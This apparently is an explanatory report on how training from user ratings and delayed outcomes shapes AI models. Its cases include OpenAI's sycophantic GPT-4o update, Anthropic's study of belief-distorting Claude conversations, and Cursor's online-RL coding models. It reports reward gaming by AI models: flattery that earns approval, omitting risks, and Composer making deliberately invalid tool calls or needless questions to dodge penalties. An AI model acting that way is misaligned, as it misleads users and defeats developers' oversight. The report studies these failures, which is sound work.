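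Delaying ratings briefly can even make things worse. In Williams and colleagues' conversations about risky decisions, the simulated users rated the chatbot again after acting on its advice. Those who did something harmful, such as trying a drug, enjoyed it at first and rated the chatbot more highly, so training taught it to leave out the risks. To prevent this, the ratings would have had to come late enough for users to feel the harm.

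### Helping people judge the answer

A developer can also help evaluators judge answers, most simply by showing them what they would otherwise miss. An evaluator who saw the failed booking in the tool's records would be much harder to fool. For long or technical answers, an AI assistant could point out possible errors, write tests for a program, or split the work into parts that are easier to check.

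In debate, two AI models argue for different answers and a judge decides between them, so exposing the other's mistakes helps a model win. Reward hacking is when a model gets high scores without doing what the developer wanted. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that debate reduces reward hacking when AI models provide the feedback, but human judges may respond differently.

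An assistant helps only with errors that it can find and explain convincingly. Wen and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that researchers had rarely tested such assistants on subtle, misleading errors, where evaluators most need help. If the developer also trains the assistant on whether people like its criticism, the assistant has the same incentive as the chatbot, because it will earn better ratings for a persuasive objection to a correct answer than for a correct objection that the evaluator doesn't understand.

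## What happened when live products learned from their users?

Experiments with simulated users can show that a model may learn to exploit ratings, but developers need a live product to find out what real users rate highly. OpenAI, Anthropic and Cursor have each published evidence from their products. OpenAI trained a version of ChatGPT partly on thumbs ratings and withdrew it within days. Anthropic studied which conversations Claude's users had rated well. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its own coding models on users' behaviour and can release a new version several times a day.

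### The ChatGPT update that test users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. A week later, the company published an explanation of what had gone wrong, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI trains these models with several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Each signal has a weight, and the weights determine what the model learns when the signals conflict. The April update added a signal calculated from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considered this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

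The update also changed the model's use of memory and gave it more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the model's primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small added signal can be enough to make training favour flattery. In a hypothetical example, an honest answer scores 0.70 on the primary signal and 0.50 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering one scores 0.60 and 0.90. If only the primary signal counts, training favours the honest answer. If the thumbs signal makes up a quarter of the total, the honest answer scores 0.65 and the flattering one 0.675, so training favours the flattering answer.

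The results of OpenAI's standard pre-launch tests generally looked good. A small number of users also seemed to like the new model in an A/B test that compared thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. None of OpenAI's launch-approval tests measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave, discouraged it.

OpenAI also had experts chat with the model. None of them explicitly flagged sycophancy, but some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company launched the update despite these impressions because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

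An average rating can rise while some users get much worse answers. For example, 86% of an old model's ratings might be thumbs-up. A new model might raise this to 88% in 95% of conversations but lower it to 66% in the other 5%, where people want frank advice. Its overall figure would be 86.9%, so it would win the test. OpenAI said its A/B tests lacked the right signals to show sycophancy in enough detail. More detailed figures would help in a case like this, but not if the people who wanted frank advice also liked being flattered.

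### Three days to notice, five to undo

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, the company had concluded from early usage and feedback that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night, to reduce the harm quickly, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the older version, which took about 24 hours. On Tuesday afternoon, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that free users had the old version back and that he hoped paid users would get it later that day, as Fortune reported.

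The fault had received good ratings, but public complaints helped expose it within days. Willison (2025), a software developer and blogger, called it a big story and had heard from several journalists who wanted to cover it.

The people who complained were probably judging the answers differently from the people who rated them. A user who clicks thumbs-up is usually judging one answer to their own question, and praise for their own idea is easy to like. When they post the answer online, strangers can see when the idea is bad. Social media also let users compare answers with each other, which they couldn't do through ChatGPT's feedback buttons.

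It also helped that the change was sudden and affected many people at once. Users could remember how ChatGPT had behaved the week before, and they needed no special knowledge to recognise flattery. If the model had become sycophantic gradually over a year, or had started giving slightly wrong tax deadlines instead, users would probably have taken much longer to notice.

How much the thumbs ratings contributed is uncertain. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report a test in which it removed only the thumbs signal. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the system prompt, which told the model to "try to match the user's vibe". If the claim is right, the prompt may also have made the problem worse. OpenAI's quick change to the prompt fits this explanation, but a new prompt can also restrain behaviour that came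 from training.

### What OpenAI says about user ratings now

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to give its expert testers' impressions more weight. It also said it would treat behaviour problems, including hallucination and deception, as reasons to block a launch even when A/B tests look good. OpenAI also planned to let some users try new models early and give direct feedback. These commitments address the decision to launch, and none of them rules out training on thumbs ratings.

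In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would instead give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In August 2025, in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, it said it had "changed how we use feedback", without explaining how, and was improving how it measured usefulness over time. In the same post, OpenAI said it cares less about time spent in the product than about whether people get what they came for, but that it also pays attention to whether they return daily, weekly or monthly.

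This should help with answers that people enjoy at first and regret later, but not with errors that they never discover.

GPT-4o's popularity also appears to have come partly from training on users' preferences. In a Wall Street Journal report excerpted by ziyunli in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, people involved in the training described a method that OpenAI internally called "local user preference optimization". It used head-to-head comparisons that ChatGPT displayed millions of times a day. Early versions of GPT-4o trained heavily this way improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning. The report is second-hand and gives no figures, but it suggests that a model can become much more popular with little gain in capability.

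When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, 0.1% of ChatGPT users were still choosing the model every day. Fortune (2026) estimated that this could be about 100,000 people. Some of them objected that the newer GPT-5.2 didn't understand them in the same way. OpenAI had added safeguards to GPT-5.2 that discouraged the kind of relationship these users had formed with GPT-4o. A company that based its decision on their satisfaction would have kept GPT-4o.

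### How Anthropic looked for harmful conversations

Anthropic studied the same problem on a larger scale and with more detailed categories in *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026). The researchers analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025, looking for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. They call this "disempowerment potential" because a conversation log can show that harm was likely but usually not that it happened.

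They rated each kind of distortion on four levels:

| Level | Beliefs | Value judgements | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Claude is accurate and corrects misunderstandings | Claude helps users work out their own values | Users decide for themselves |
| Mild | Claude leaves a minor error uncorrected, such as a wrong statistic | Users occasionally ask for its opinion | Users ask about small decisions, such as when to send a message |
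| Moderate | Claude supports a questionable belief | Users regularly ask it what is right or wrong | Users regularly hand over significant decisions |
| Severe | Claude confirms a delusion or makes something up | Users systematically leave moral judgements to it | Users hand over many decisions in several areas of life |

For example, a user might worry that some common symptoms mean they have a rare disease. If Claude points out that many conditions cause these symptoms and recommends seeing a doctor, the level is "none". If it confirms the diagnosis without reservation, the level is "severe".

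A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations where none of this was relevant, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human rating. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, since a model that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". Haiku also wrongly removed slightly more than a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe problems.

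Severe cases were rare. Anthropic reported them in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Mild cases were much more common, occurring in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. At 100 million chatbot conversations a day, the rate for beliefs would mean about 76,000 severe cases. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe problem of some kind.

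Claude distorted beliefs more often by agreeing with something the user already believed, such as a theory that colleagues were conspiring against them, than by inventing facts, which it seldom did. Users find these errors especially hard to notice because the answer matches what they expected to hear.

### Higher ratings for riskier conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues applied the same method to more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the full set did. This was true for beliefs, value judgements and actions, and in every subject area.

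The researchers then looked at conversations with signs that the harm had actually occurred. Approval fell well below the baseline when users seemed to have acted against their own values or made a moral judgement that wasn't really theirs. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude wrote, and came back to say things like "it wasn't me". But approval stayed above the baseline when users had adopted a false belief and seemed to have acted on it. Most of these users still held the belief, even though some had ended relationships or lost money because of it.

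Approval fell partly because of how the researchers identified these cases. They often recognised the harm because the user had expressed regret, and someone who writes "you made me do stupid things" is likely to click thumbs-down as well. So the result doesn't show that everyone who is harmed rates the conversation badly.

The researchers could see regret only if the user returned to the same conversation and expressed it. Someone who sent a hurtful message and lost a friend may never have told Claude, or may have mentioned it in a new chat that the researchers couldn't connect to the old one. They found signs of harmful actions in 0.018% of the December conversations and signs of harm from false beliefs in 0.048%. They consider both figures likely lower limits.

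The ratings have other limits. People who leave ratings may differ from those who don't. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, so a user may have liked one part and ignored the harmful one. The researchers also couldn't tell how the same user would have rated a better answer. Still, the data are evidence against the idea that users reliably give lower ratings to answers that mislead them.

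The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe problems rose over the year, particularly from about June 2025. Claude may have changed, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems. Sharma, McCain and colleagues also suggest that a more capable model may give people fewer obvious failures to complain about, so these conversations make up a larger share of the remaining feedback. The mix of conversations in a feedback database can therefore change even if the rate of harmful conversations stays the same.

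They also tested whether a reward model that Anthropic had trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers would give higher scores to the same behaviour. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 answers to each of 360 artificial prompts designed to provoke that behaviour, then selected the answers that the reward model scored highest. This selection did not make harmful answers much more or less common.

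This is probably better than the raw thumbs ratings would have produced, but a developer would want the reward model to make such answers rarer. The AI grader labelled the answers inconsistently, which could have hidden a small effect. The study does not claim that Anthropic trained Claude directly on the thumbs ratings.

### Cursor's autocomplete model

Cursor trains models and runs the product where people use them, so it can observe users' reactions directly. One of its models, Tab, handles more than 400 million requests a day. It predicts what a programmer will do next and may show a suggestion.

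Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified version of the reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If *p* is the chance that the programmer accepts, the average reward for showing a suggestion is:

0.75 × *p* − 0.25 × (1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

Tab therefore does best by showing a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The average reward is 0.05 at a 30% chance and -0.05 at 20%. The real formula also accounts for the suggestion's length and whether Tab could go on to suggest changes elsewhere in the code.

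Cursor releases a version of Tab, records which suggestions users accept, adjusts the model to make the rewarded choices more likely, and releases the result. Each round needs fresh data because the training method works properly only with suggestions from the version it is training. In September 2025, each round took one and a half to two hours.

The new version made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions stayed almost the same (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). For example, if users had accepted 25 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now see 79 and accept about 25, so rejections would fall from 75 to 54.

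Programmers would welcome fewer interruptions, so this is a real improvement, though it doesn't show that the accepted code was more often correct.

### Cursor's coding agent

Cursor later used a similar method for Composer, a model that edits files and runs commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes the process, which can produce a new version every five hours. The company collects users' reactions to the current version, converts them into rewards and updates the model. It then runs tests to check that the new version isn't significantly worse, and releases it if the results are good.

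In an A/B test in 2026, the training increased the persistence of Composer's edits by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. The model also responded 10.3% faster. Jackson and colleagues don't give the starting levels or the margins of error, so the size of these gains is hard to judge. Persistence and follow-ups also measure users' reactions, which the training rewarded, so an independent check of the code would be better evidence that it had improved.

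Cursor also describes two ways Composer learned to avoid bad rewards. In one case, the problem involved the tools Composer calls to read files or run commands. Cursor originally discarded training examples that contained an invalid tool call. The model learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because a discarded example couldn't count against it. Cursor fixed this by treating invalid calls as failures.

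The other, less obvious method was to ask the user a question instead of making a risky edit. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so asking could avoid a penalty. Suppose an edit earns 1 if the user keeps it and −1 if the user rejects it, while a question earns 0. An edit with a 40% chance of being kept earns −0.2 on average, so asking a question earns more, even if it barely helps the user. Cursor's engineers noticed through monitoring that Composer was making fewer edits, and they changed the reward.

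Tab and Composer had both learned to avoid acting when failure was likely. Cursor wanted this from Tab, because a programmer can easily carry on without a suggestion, but it was a fault in Composer, whose users had asked it to do the work.

Jackson and colleagues argue that this kind of cheating is harder to get away with among real users than in a simulation, because people trying to finish their work are less forgiving. They also say that each attempt to cheat becomes a bug report that helps them improve the training. The argument is persuasive for broken calls and needless questions, which leave work undone. It is less persuasive for code that looks finished but contains a hidden error, because the user sees nothing wrong.

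This matters more because the cycle is so fast. Users usually react within an hour of an edit, but some errors take months to appear. If Composer wrote the tax deadline function, with its December error, in mid-November and customers received penalty notices 80 days later, Cursor could have released nearly 400 new versions in between, while its training treated the function as a success.

Cursor expects future agents to work for hours before they return to the user. Feedback will then be rarer, but Jackson and colleagues expect it to be clearer because users will judge a complete result. That may be true when the result visibly works or fails. But a user who receives several hours of work at once may read less of it.

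### Which faults came to light?

| Product | What the signal favoured | How the fault came to light | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Flattery and agreement | Feedback and complaints after launch | About three days |
| Claude | Conversations that could distort beliefs or choices | A later study by Anthropic, which also found some users' regret | Up to about a year |
| Composer | Avoiding difficult edits | Cursor's monitoring, at least for needless questions | Not disclosed |

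ChatGPT's users quickly exposed its sycophancy once they could compare what it told different people. Some of Claude's users recognised the harm after acting on its advice, but those who had adopted false beliefs mostly kept approving of the conversations. Composer's users could easily see its needless questions, but a single question could seem reasonable, and the fault became clear only when engineers looked at the totals.

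None of the three companies reported whether training on users' reactions had made plausible factual errors more common.

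## In which uses does the developer later learn the true outcome?

A developer that knew which of its model's answers had turned out wrong could count plausible errors directly, without relying on users' reactions. This requires four conditions: the outcome happens and someone records it, someone can link it to the model's output, it reaches the developer, and it arrives soon enough for the developer to act on it.

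The shop owner's penalty notice is recorded, but it doesn't clearly meet the other conditions. The tax office keeps a copy but doesn't know that a chatbot supplied the wrong date, and has no reason to write to the developer. If the shop owner sent the notice in herself two months later, the developer might already have replaced the model.

Many other uses of AI do better, though the outcome often belongs to someone else.

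| Use | Who holds the outcome | Usual wait | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather forecast | The weather service | Hours to days | Few |
| Driverless taxi | The company that runs it | Minutes to hours for a crash | Crashes are rare |
| Forecast of a public event | Anyone | Until the event | Distant events take too long |
| Card payment | The cardholder's bank | Days to about two months | Blocked payments have no outcome |
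| Sepsis alert in a hospital | The hospital | Hours to days | Definitions of sepsis differ |
| Cancer scan | The patient's later doctors | Up to several years for a missed tumour | The tumour may surface elsewhere |
| Chatbot's medical or legal advice | The user, a doctor or a court | Days to years | Nothing links the outcome to the chat |

### Forecasts and crashes

Weather forecasting meets all four conditions. A forecast names a place and a time, and instruments record what happened there. Forecasters also have an established way to score probabilities, the Brier score, which Glenn Brier published in *Monthly Weather Review* in 1950. The score is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower is better. A 70% forecast of rain scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry.

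If it rains on 70% of such days, a forecaster who always says 70% gets an average Brier score of 0.21, while one who says 95% to sound more certain gets about 0.27. Unwarranted confidence therefore worsens a forecaster's Brier score, although it can raise a chatbot's ratings.

Researchers now train language models in the same way. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) used more than 2,100 questions from the betting site Polymarket whose answers were already known. The model could search the web, but filters hid pages published after each question's cutoff date so that it couldn't look up the result. Its calibration, meaning how well its stated probabilities matched how often things happened, improved by 30% to 40%. On 265 questions, it scored 0.254 on a variant of the Brier score. Claude Opus 4.5, which is much more expensive to run, scored 0.256, a difference too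 small to show which model forecasts better.

Using old questions avoids the wait for outcomes. *FutureWorld* (2026) instead describes a system in which models forecast events that haven't happened yet, and a daily cycle trains them on the results as they come in. Three open-source models improved over successive days of this training. *AlphaBet* (2026) uses one outcome to train forecasts made at several dates before the event, so the model learns more from each result.

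A developer can check an election forecast against the public result, but it can't find out whether a user's landlord returned the deposit unless the user reports it.

A company that runs driverless taxis can also readily learn the true outcome of a collision, because it owns the cars and their sensors record the collision along with what the software was doing. A carmaker that sells its cars has this record only if the car transmits it or the owner hands it over. Crashes are also too rare for developers to learn much from them about everyday mistakes, such as braking hard for a plastic bag, which may only annoy a passenger.

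### How news of card fraud travels back

When a cardholder disputes a payment as fraudulent, the bank can take the money back from the seller, which is called a chargeback. Each chargeback identifies the disputed payment, so the company that scored the payment for fraud can easily link the chargeback to that payment.

The true outcome takes longer to learn for card fraud than for weather. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) reports that, in a working system, banks had blocked only 1% of misused cards within an hour of the first fraud and 30% within a day. They blocked most within a week to ten days. Manapat said in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a 2018 talk about his work at the payment company Stripe, that cardholders might take two months to notice a fraud and formally dispute it. Stripe also receives earlier warnings from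 card networks and banks.

A chargeback still depends on someone noticing the fraud. *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) points out that some customers rarely check their card statements. An undisputed payment may therefore be an unnoticed fraud, which a model trained on chargebacks will learn to treat as genuine.

### Why a blocked payment never shows whether it was fraud

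If a fraud-detection system blocks a payment, there is no charge to dispute, so nobody finds out whether the customer was honest. This is the selective-labels problem, in which a decision determines whether the outcome becomes known. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) notes that lenders see repayment or default only on loans they make, and employers see job performance only for people they hire. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes the same problem in bail decisions, where a judge who keeps a defendant in jail can't learn whether that person would have returned for trial.

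Selective labels do more harm than delay alone. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) explains that if the delay is unrelated to the model's decision and to the true answer, the measured accuracy is only out of date. But the accuracy figure can be wrong however long the developer waits if the model's decisions determine which outcomes arrive.

Manapat illustrated this with invented numbers. A system gives each of a million payments a risk score from 0 to 100 and blocks the 100,000 that score above 50. Of the 900,000 it lets through, 10,000 turn out to be fraudulent. The company then knows how much fraud it missed, but not how much it stopped. If 90,000 of the blocked payments were fraudulent, the system catches 90% of all fraud. If only 5,000 were, it catches a third and blocks 95,000 legitimate payments.

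The usual remedy is to let through a random sample of the payments the system would otherwise block. In Manapat's example, the company allows 5% of 100,000 such payments, or 5,000, and 4,000 prove fraudulent. Each allowed payment represents 20, so about 80,000 of the 100,000 are fraudulent and about 20,000 are honest. The system therefore catches about 80,000 of 90,000 frauds, or 89%.

Skipping this step also makes a company's next model worse. Manapat described retraining a fraud model after a year with the same method and the same amount of data, and getting much worse results. He blamed the earlier model, which had been blocking the payments needed to train its successor. A common theory was that criminals had adapted, but he thought this couldn't explain such a large drop. The company can instead train on the few such payments it lets through, counting each one 20 times.

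Letting fraud through costs money, so Manapat recommended allowing more payments that score just above 50, where the model is least sure, and very few that score near 100. But a payment with a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting through counts as 10,000 payments when it does. Stripe's first estimates of its own accuracy fluctuated because single payments like this kept entering and leaving the 90-day measurement period.

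This remedy can't always be used outside payments. A hospital can't withhold treatment at random from patients a model classifies as dangerously ill. It can more easily test a random sample of the patients the model classifies as healthy, as in the earlier example of biopsies after negative screening tests.

### Learning before all the outcomes are in

The simplest way to handle delay is to wait. In Manapat's account, Stripe trained a model at the end of December using payments only up to the end of October, to give disputes 60 days to arrive. When the new model went into use, its training data therefore included no fraud from the last two months.

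A developer can model the delay instead of waiting. *Predictive Modeling with Delayed Information* (2018) describes a fraud-control system that makes predictions using recent payments for which only some of the chargebacks have arrived. Suppose 40% of chargebacks usually arrive within two weeks, and a company has received 80 for payments that are two weeks old. It can expect about 200 in total and act on that estimate now.

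The estimate depends on the delay staying the same. If criminals switch to small purchases that cardholders take longer to notice, the 80 might be only 20% of an eventual total of 400. Frauds that nobody ever disputes don't appear in either figure.

### When the developer and the hospital disagree

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model.

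Epic reported an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. AUC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers reported an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 stays at their own hospital in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. The model missed 67% of sepsis cases even though it raised an alert in 18% of all stays, and only about one alert in eight was for a patient who had sepsis.

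Epic and the Michigan team had measured different outcomes. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic counted cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so a prediction could count as correct even if a doctor was already treating the patient. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the US health authorities and excluded alerts that came after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a definition that mattered less to patients.

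Epic replied that the researchers hadn't allowed for the tuning hospitals should do before using the model, and that Michigan had set a low threshold for alerts, as Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reported. Tuning might well have helped, but the threshold can't explain the low AUC, which covers all thresholds. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms only by missing more cases.

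A later study of more than 800,000 patient encounters suggests that no single figure could have been right for every hospital. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis cases, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

In 2022, Epic released a second version that addressed some of the criticisms and that hospitals could adjust to their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, which this time supported Epic's own range of 0.83 to 0.86. The first version, run silently on the same patients, had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84.

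The new model still raises many false alarms. When Wong and colleagues set it to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The higher AUC figures treat each hospital visit as one case. When the researchers judged every score from the whole stay separately, the AUC fell to between 0.72 and 0.83.

Selective labels affect these results too. The study counted patients as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, so an untreated case couldn't count as one the model missed. An alert may also prompt a doctor to place those orders, which helps the patient meet the definition and makes the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues found that recorded sepsis rates didn't change after the new version arrived, which makes a large new distortion less likely. But the hospitals were already using alerts from the old version, and the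 recorded rates leave out cases that doctors never recognised.

A hospital holds both the alerts and the patients' records, so it can check one against the other within months if it has the staff. The findings don't necessarily change what other hospitals use. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations still had Epic's original model.

### Missed tumours and missing reports

Developers of AI tools that read scans wait longer to learn the true outcome. Further tests often reveal a false alarm quickly. But a tumour that the tool missed may not cause symptoms for a year or more, and the patient may then go to a different hospital, where nobody looks at the old scan. The European Society of Radiology's *AI medical device post-market surveillance regulations* lists missed lesions in cancer diagnosis as a latent risk that makers should monitor after they sell a tool.

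Similar delays existed long before AI. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives the example of thalidomide, a drug that chemists could make before biologists could check its long-term side effects.

Makers can also learn from problem reports, but few seem to exist. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied 903 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by August 2024, 692 of them for radiology. They searched the FDA's database of reported problems and the safety notices of 18 European countries, and found nothing about 826 of the 903.

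Those 826 devices did not necessarily work well. Makers had recalled 43 of the 903, at a median of 458 days after authorisation, and 22 of the recalled devices had no report in either source, even though somebody had found a fault in each. The researchers searched by the names of devices and makers, so they may have missed some reports, and hospitals may have barely used some of the devices. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* also questions whether the FDA's database captures problems specific to AI.

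### Why a chatbot's advice rarely gets an outcome

Suppose a chatbot tells a man that his rash is harmless, and three weeks later a doctor diagnoses Lyme disease. The diagnosis goes into his medical record, but the record probably doesn't mention the chatbot, and no routine process sends it to the developer. If he never sees a doctor, he may never be diagnosed.

The advice can also prevent the outcome that would show whether it was needed, as blocking a payment does. If the chatbot tells him to see a doctor at once and he recovers after early treatment, nobody can be sure that he would have become seriously ill without the treatment.

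Developers often can't learn whether a legal answer was right, because no court ever decides the question. A tenant might ask whether an eviction notice is valid, be told that it isn't, and then agree with the landlord to move out anyway. If the case did go to court, a ruling might take a year, and it could depend on missing paperwork or a poor lawyer as well as on the law.

The correct answer to a factual question, such as when a treaty came into force, already exists. The developer could check a model's answer the same day, but has nobody to check millions of them. Having a model check them only partly solves this. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models gain more from checking answers to Sudoku and some kinds of mathematics than from checking factual recall, where the checker needs essentially the same knowledge as the model that answered. A model that hasn't learned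 the treaty's date therefore needs an outside source to check it.

Many medical and business questions have no single agreed answer. *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026) notes that developers mainly have to rely on expensive human experts or AI graders for these questions. Both can find errors, but they give an opinion about the answer and can't report what happened to the person who followed it.

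### Do models improve fastest where outcomes can be checked?

Some AI researchers think that AI will improve faster in uses where answers are easy to check than in others. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, argues that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Karpathy made a similar argument in November 2025, in a passage quoted by Willison, and added that a model must be able to practise by starting again, making many attempts and getting a reward for good ones.

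Even when a real outcome reaches the developer, it can be poor training feedback if the case can't be repeated. A hospital, for example, can't treat the same patient twice to see which decision was better. A coding model can run the same test thousands of times in a day. Forecasting models come closer to that because developers can train them on past questions.

*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-written software, concludes that current systems are strong and improving fast where a test, a crash or a compiler can show that the code is wrong. The evidence is thinner for work that has no such check, such as the accuracy of written documentation, and failures there tend to go unnoticed. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes a similar gap between impressive engineering and weak attempts at original research. But the post also suggests that a task may look impossible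 to verify partly because today's models are bad at it.

The best evidence on the other side is *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), which draws on thousands of workers' evaluations of how well AI did tasks from ordinary jobs. Success rates rose quickly, and at a similar pace for short and long tasks, which suggests broad improvement rather than sudden leaps in a few areas. However, the analysis compared tasks by length, not by how easy they were to check. Workers also judged the results, so some of the rise could come from errors they didn't notice.

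*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites similar rates of progress in nine benchmark domains. This is weak evidence against the claim, because a benchmark needs answers that somebody can mark. Benchmarks can't show whether models are improving slowly or quickly at tasks that nobody can mark.

The claim is therefore more convincing about training than about progress in general. Developers can clearly train a model more easily when they can check its answers often and with little effort. Practice on code and mathematics may also make a model better at legal advice, but a developer that never sees how the tenants' cases ended can't measure the improvement.

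## What do privacy terms keep developers from seeing?

Somebody at the developer usually has to read an answer to find out whether it was right, and often nobody is allowed to. Privacy settings and contracts limit which conversations the developer keeps, how long it keeps them and who can open them. The limits tend to be loosest for personal accounts and strictest for banks, hospitals and law firms, where a wrong answer may do the most harm.

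### What the companies keep

The table shows the usual terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in autumn 2026. Deployers mostly reach a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one company's software send requests to another's.

| Type of use | How long the developer usually keeps the content | Does it train on the content? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, personal account | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | Yes, unless the user opts out |
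| Claude, personal account | Up to five years if the user allows training, otherwise 30 days | If the user allows it |
| Gemini app, personal account | 18 months, or 72 hours if the user turns off "Keep activity" | Yes, unless the user turns off "Keep activity" |
| ChatGPT or Claude, business account | Until somebody deletes it or the organisation's own time limit ends | Not by default |
| OpenAI or Claude API | Up to 30 days | Not by default |
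| API with zero data retention | Not at all after answering, with some exceptions | No |
| Claude through Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service | Amazon holds any stored content | Not by default |

OpenAI lets a limited number of staff and contractors open personal chats to investigate abuse, help a user, troubleshoot a fault, handle legal matters or, unless the user has opted out of training, improve its models. Staff or contractors could still open an opted-out user's chats to troubleshoot a fault, but they would first have to know that the fault existed. Users can also choose a temporary chat, which OpenAI doesn't train on and may keep for up to 30 days, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*.

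In *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, published on 28 August 2025, Anthropic asked users of personal accounts whether it could train on their chats. If they agreed, it would keep their chats for five years instead of 30 days. Existing users had until 8 October to decide, after which they had to choose a setting to keep using Claude. Anthropic presented this as a new choice. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, described it as a move from opt-in to opt-out, because Anthropic had previously trained only on the chats of people who turned the setting on themselves.

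Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* says that human reviewers judge whether answers were low quality, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones, which Google uses to improve its models. A reviewer can therefore catch an error that the user missed. But reviewers see only a subset of chats, and users can keep their future chats out of this review by turning off "Keep activity". The notice also warns users not to enter confidential information while that setting is on, so reviewed chats probably include less legal and medical detail than they otherwise would.

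The rules for APIs are stricter. OpenAI has not trained on API content by default since 1 March 2023. It keeps requests and answers for up to 30 days in logs it uses to look for abuse. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* also gives a 30-day limit. Anthropic's newer page, *API and data retention*, says the company doesn't keep conversation content by default, except with its most capable models. Both pages can be correct if 30 days is only an upper limit.

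Google's rules depend on the service. Its *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* distinguish paid from unpaid use. In 2025, Google let authorised employees assess prompts on its Vertex AI cloud service that its systems had flagged for abuse, but customers could ask Google not to log their prompts for this purpose.

Even keeping data for 30 days is too short to catch many errors. When the shop owner's accounting chatbot gave her the wrong tax deadline, the question and answer went through an API. By the time her penalty notice arrived two months later, the developer would normally have deleted both, and only the accounting firm might still have had a copy.

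### What survives under zero retention

Under zero data retention, a developer that heard about the error even a day later would have no record to check. Customers generally have to apply for this arrangement, and it has exceptions. OpenAI still keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, and some API features store data regardless. Anthropic may keep flagged content for up to two years.

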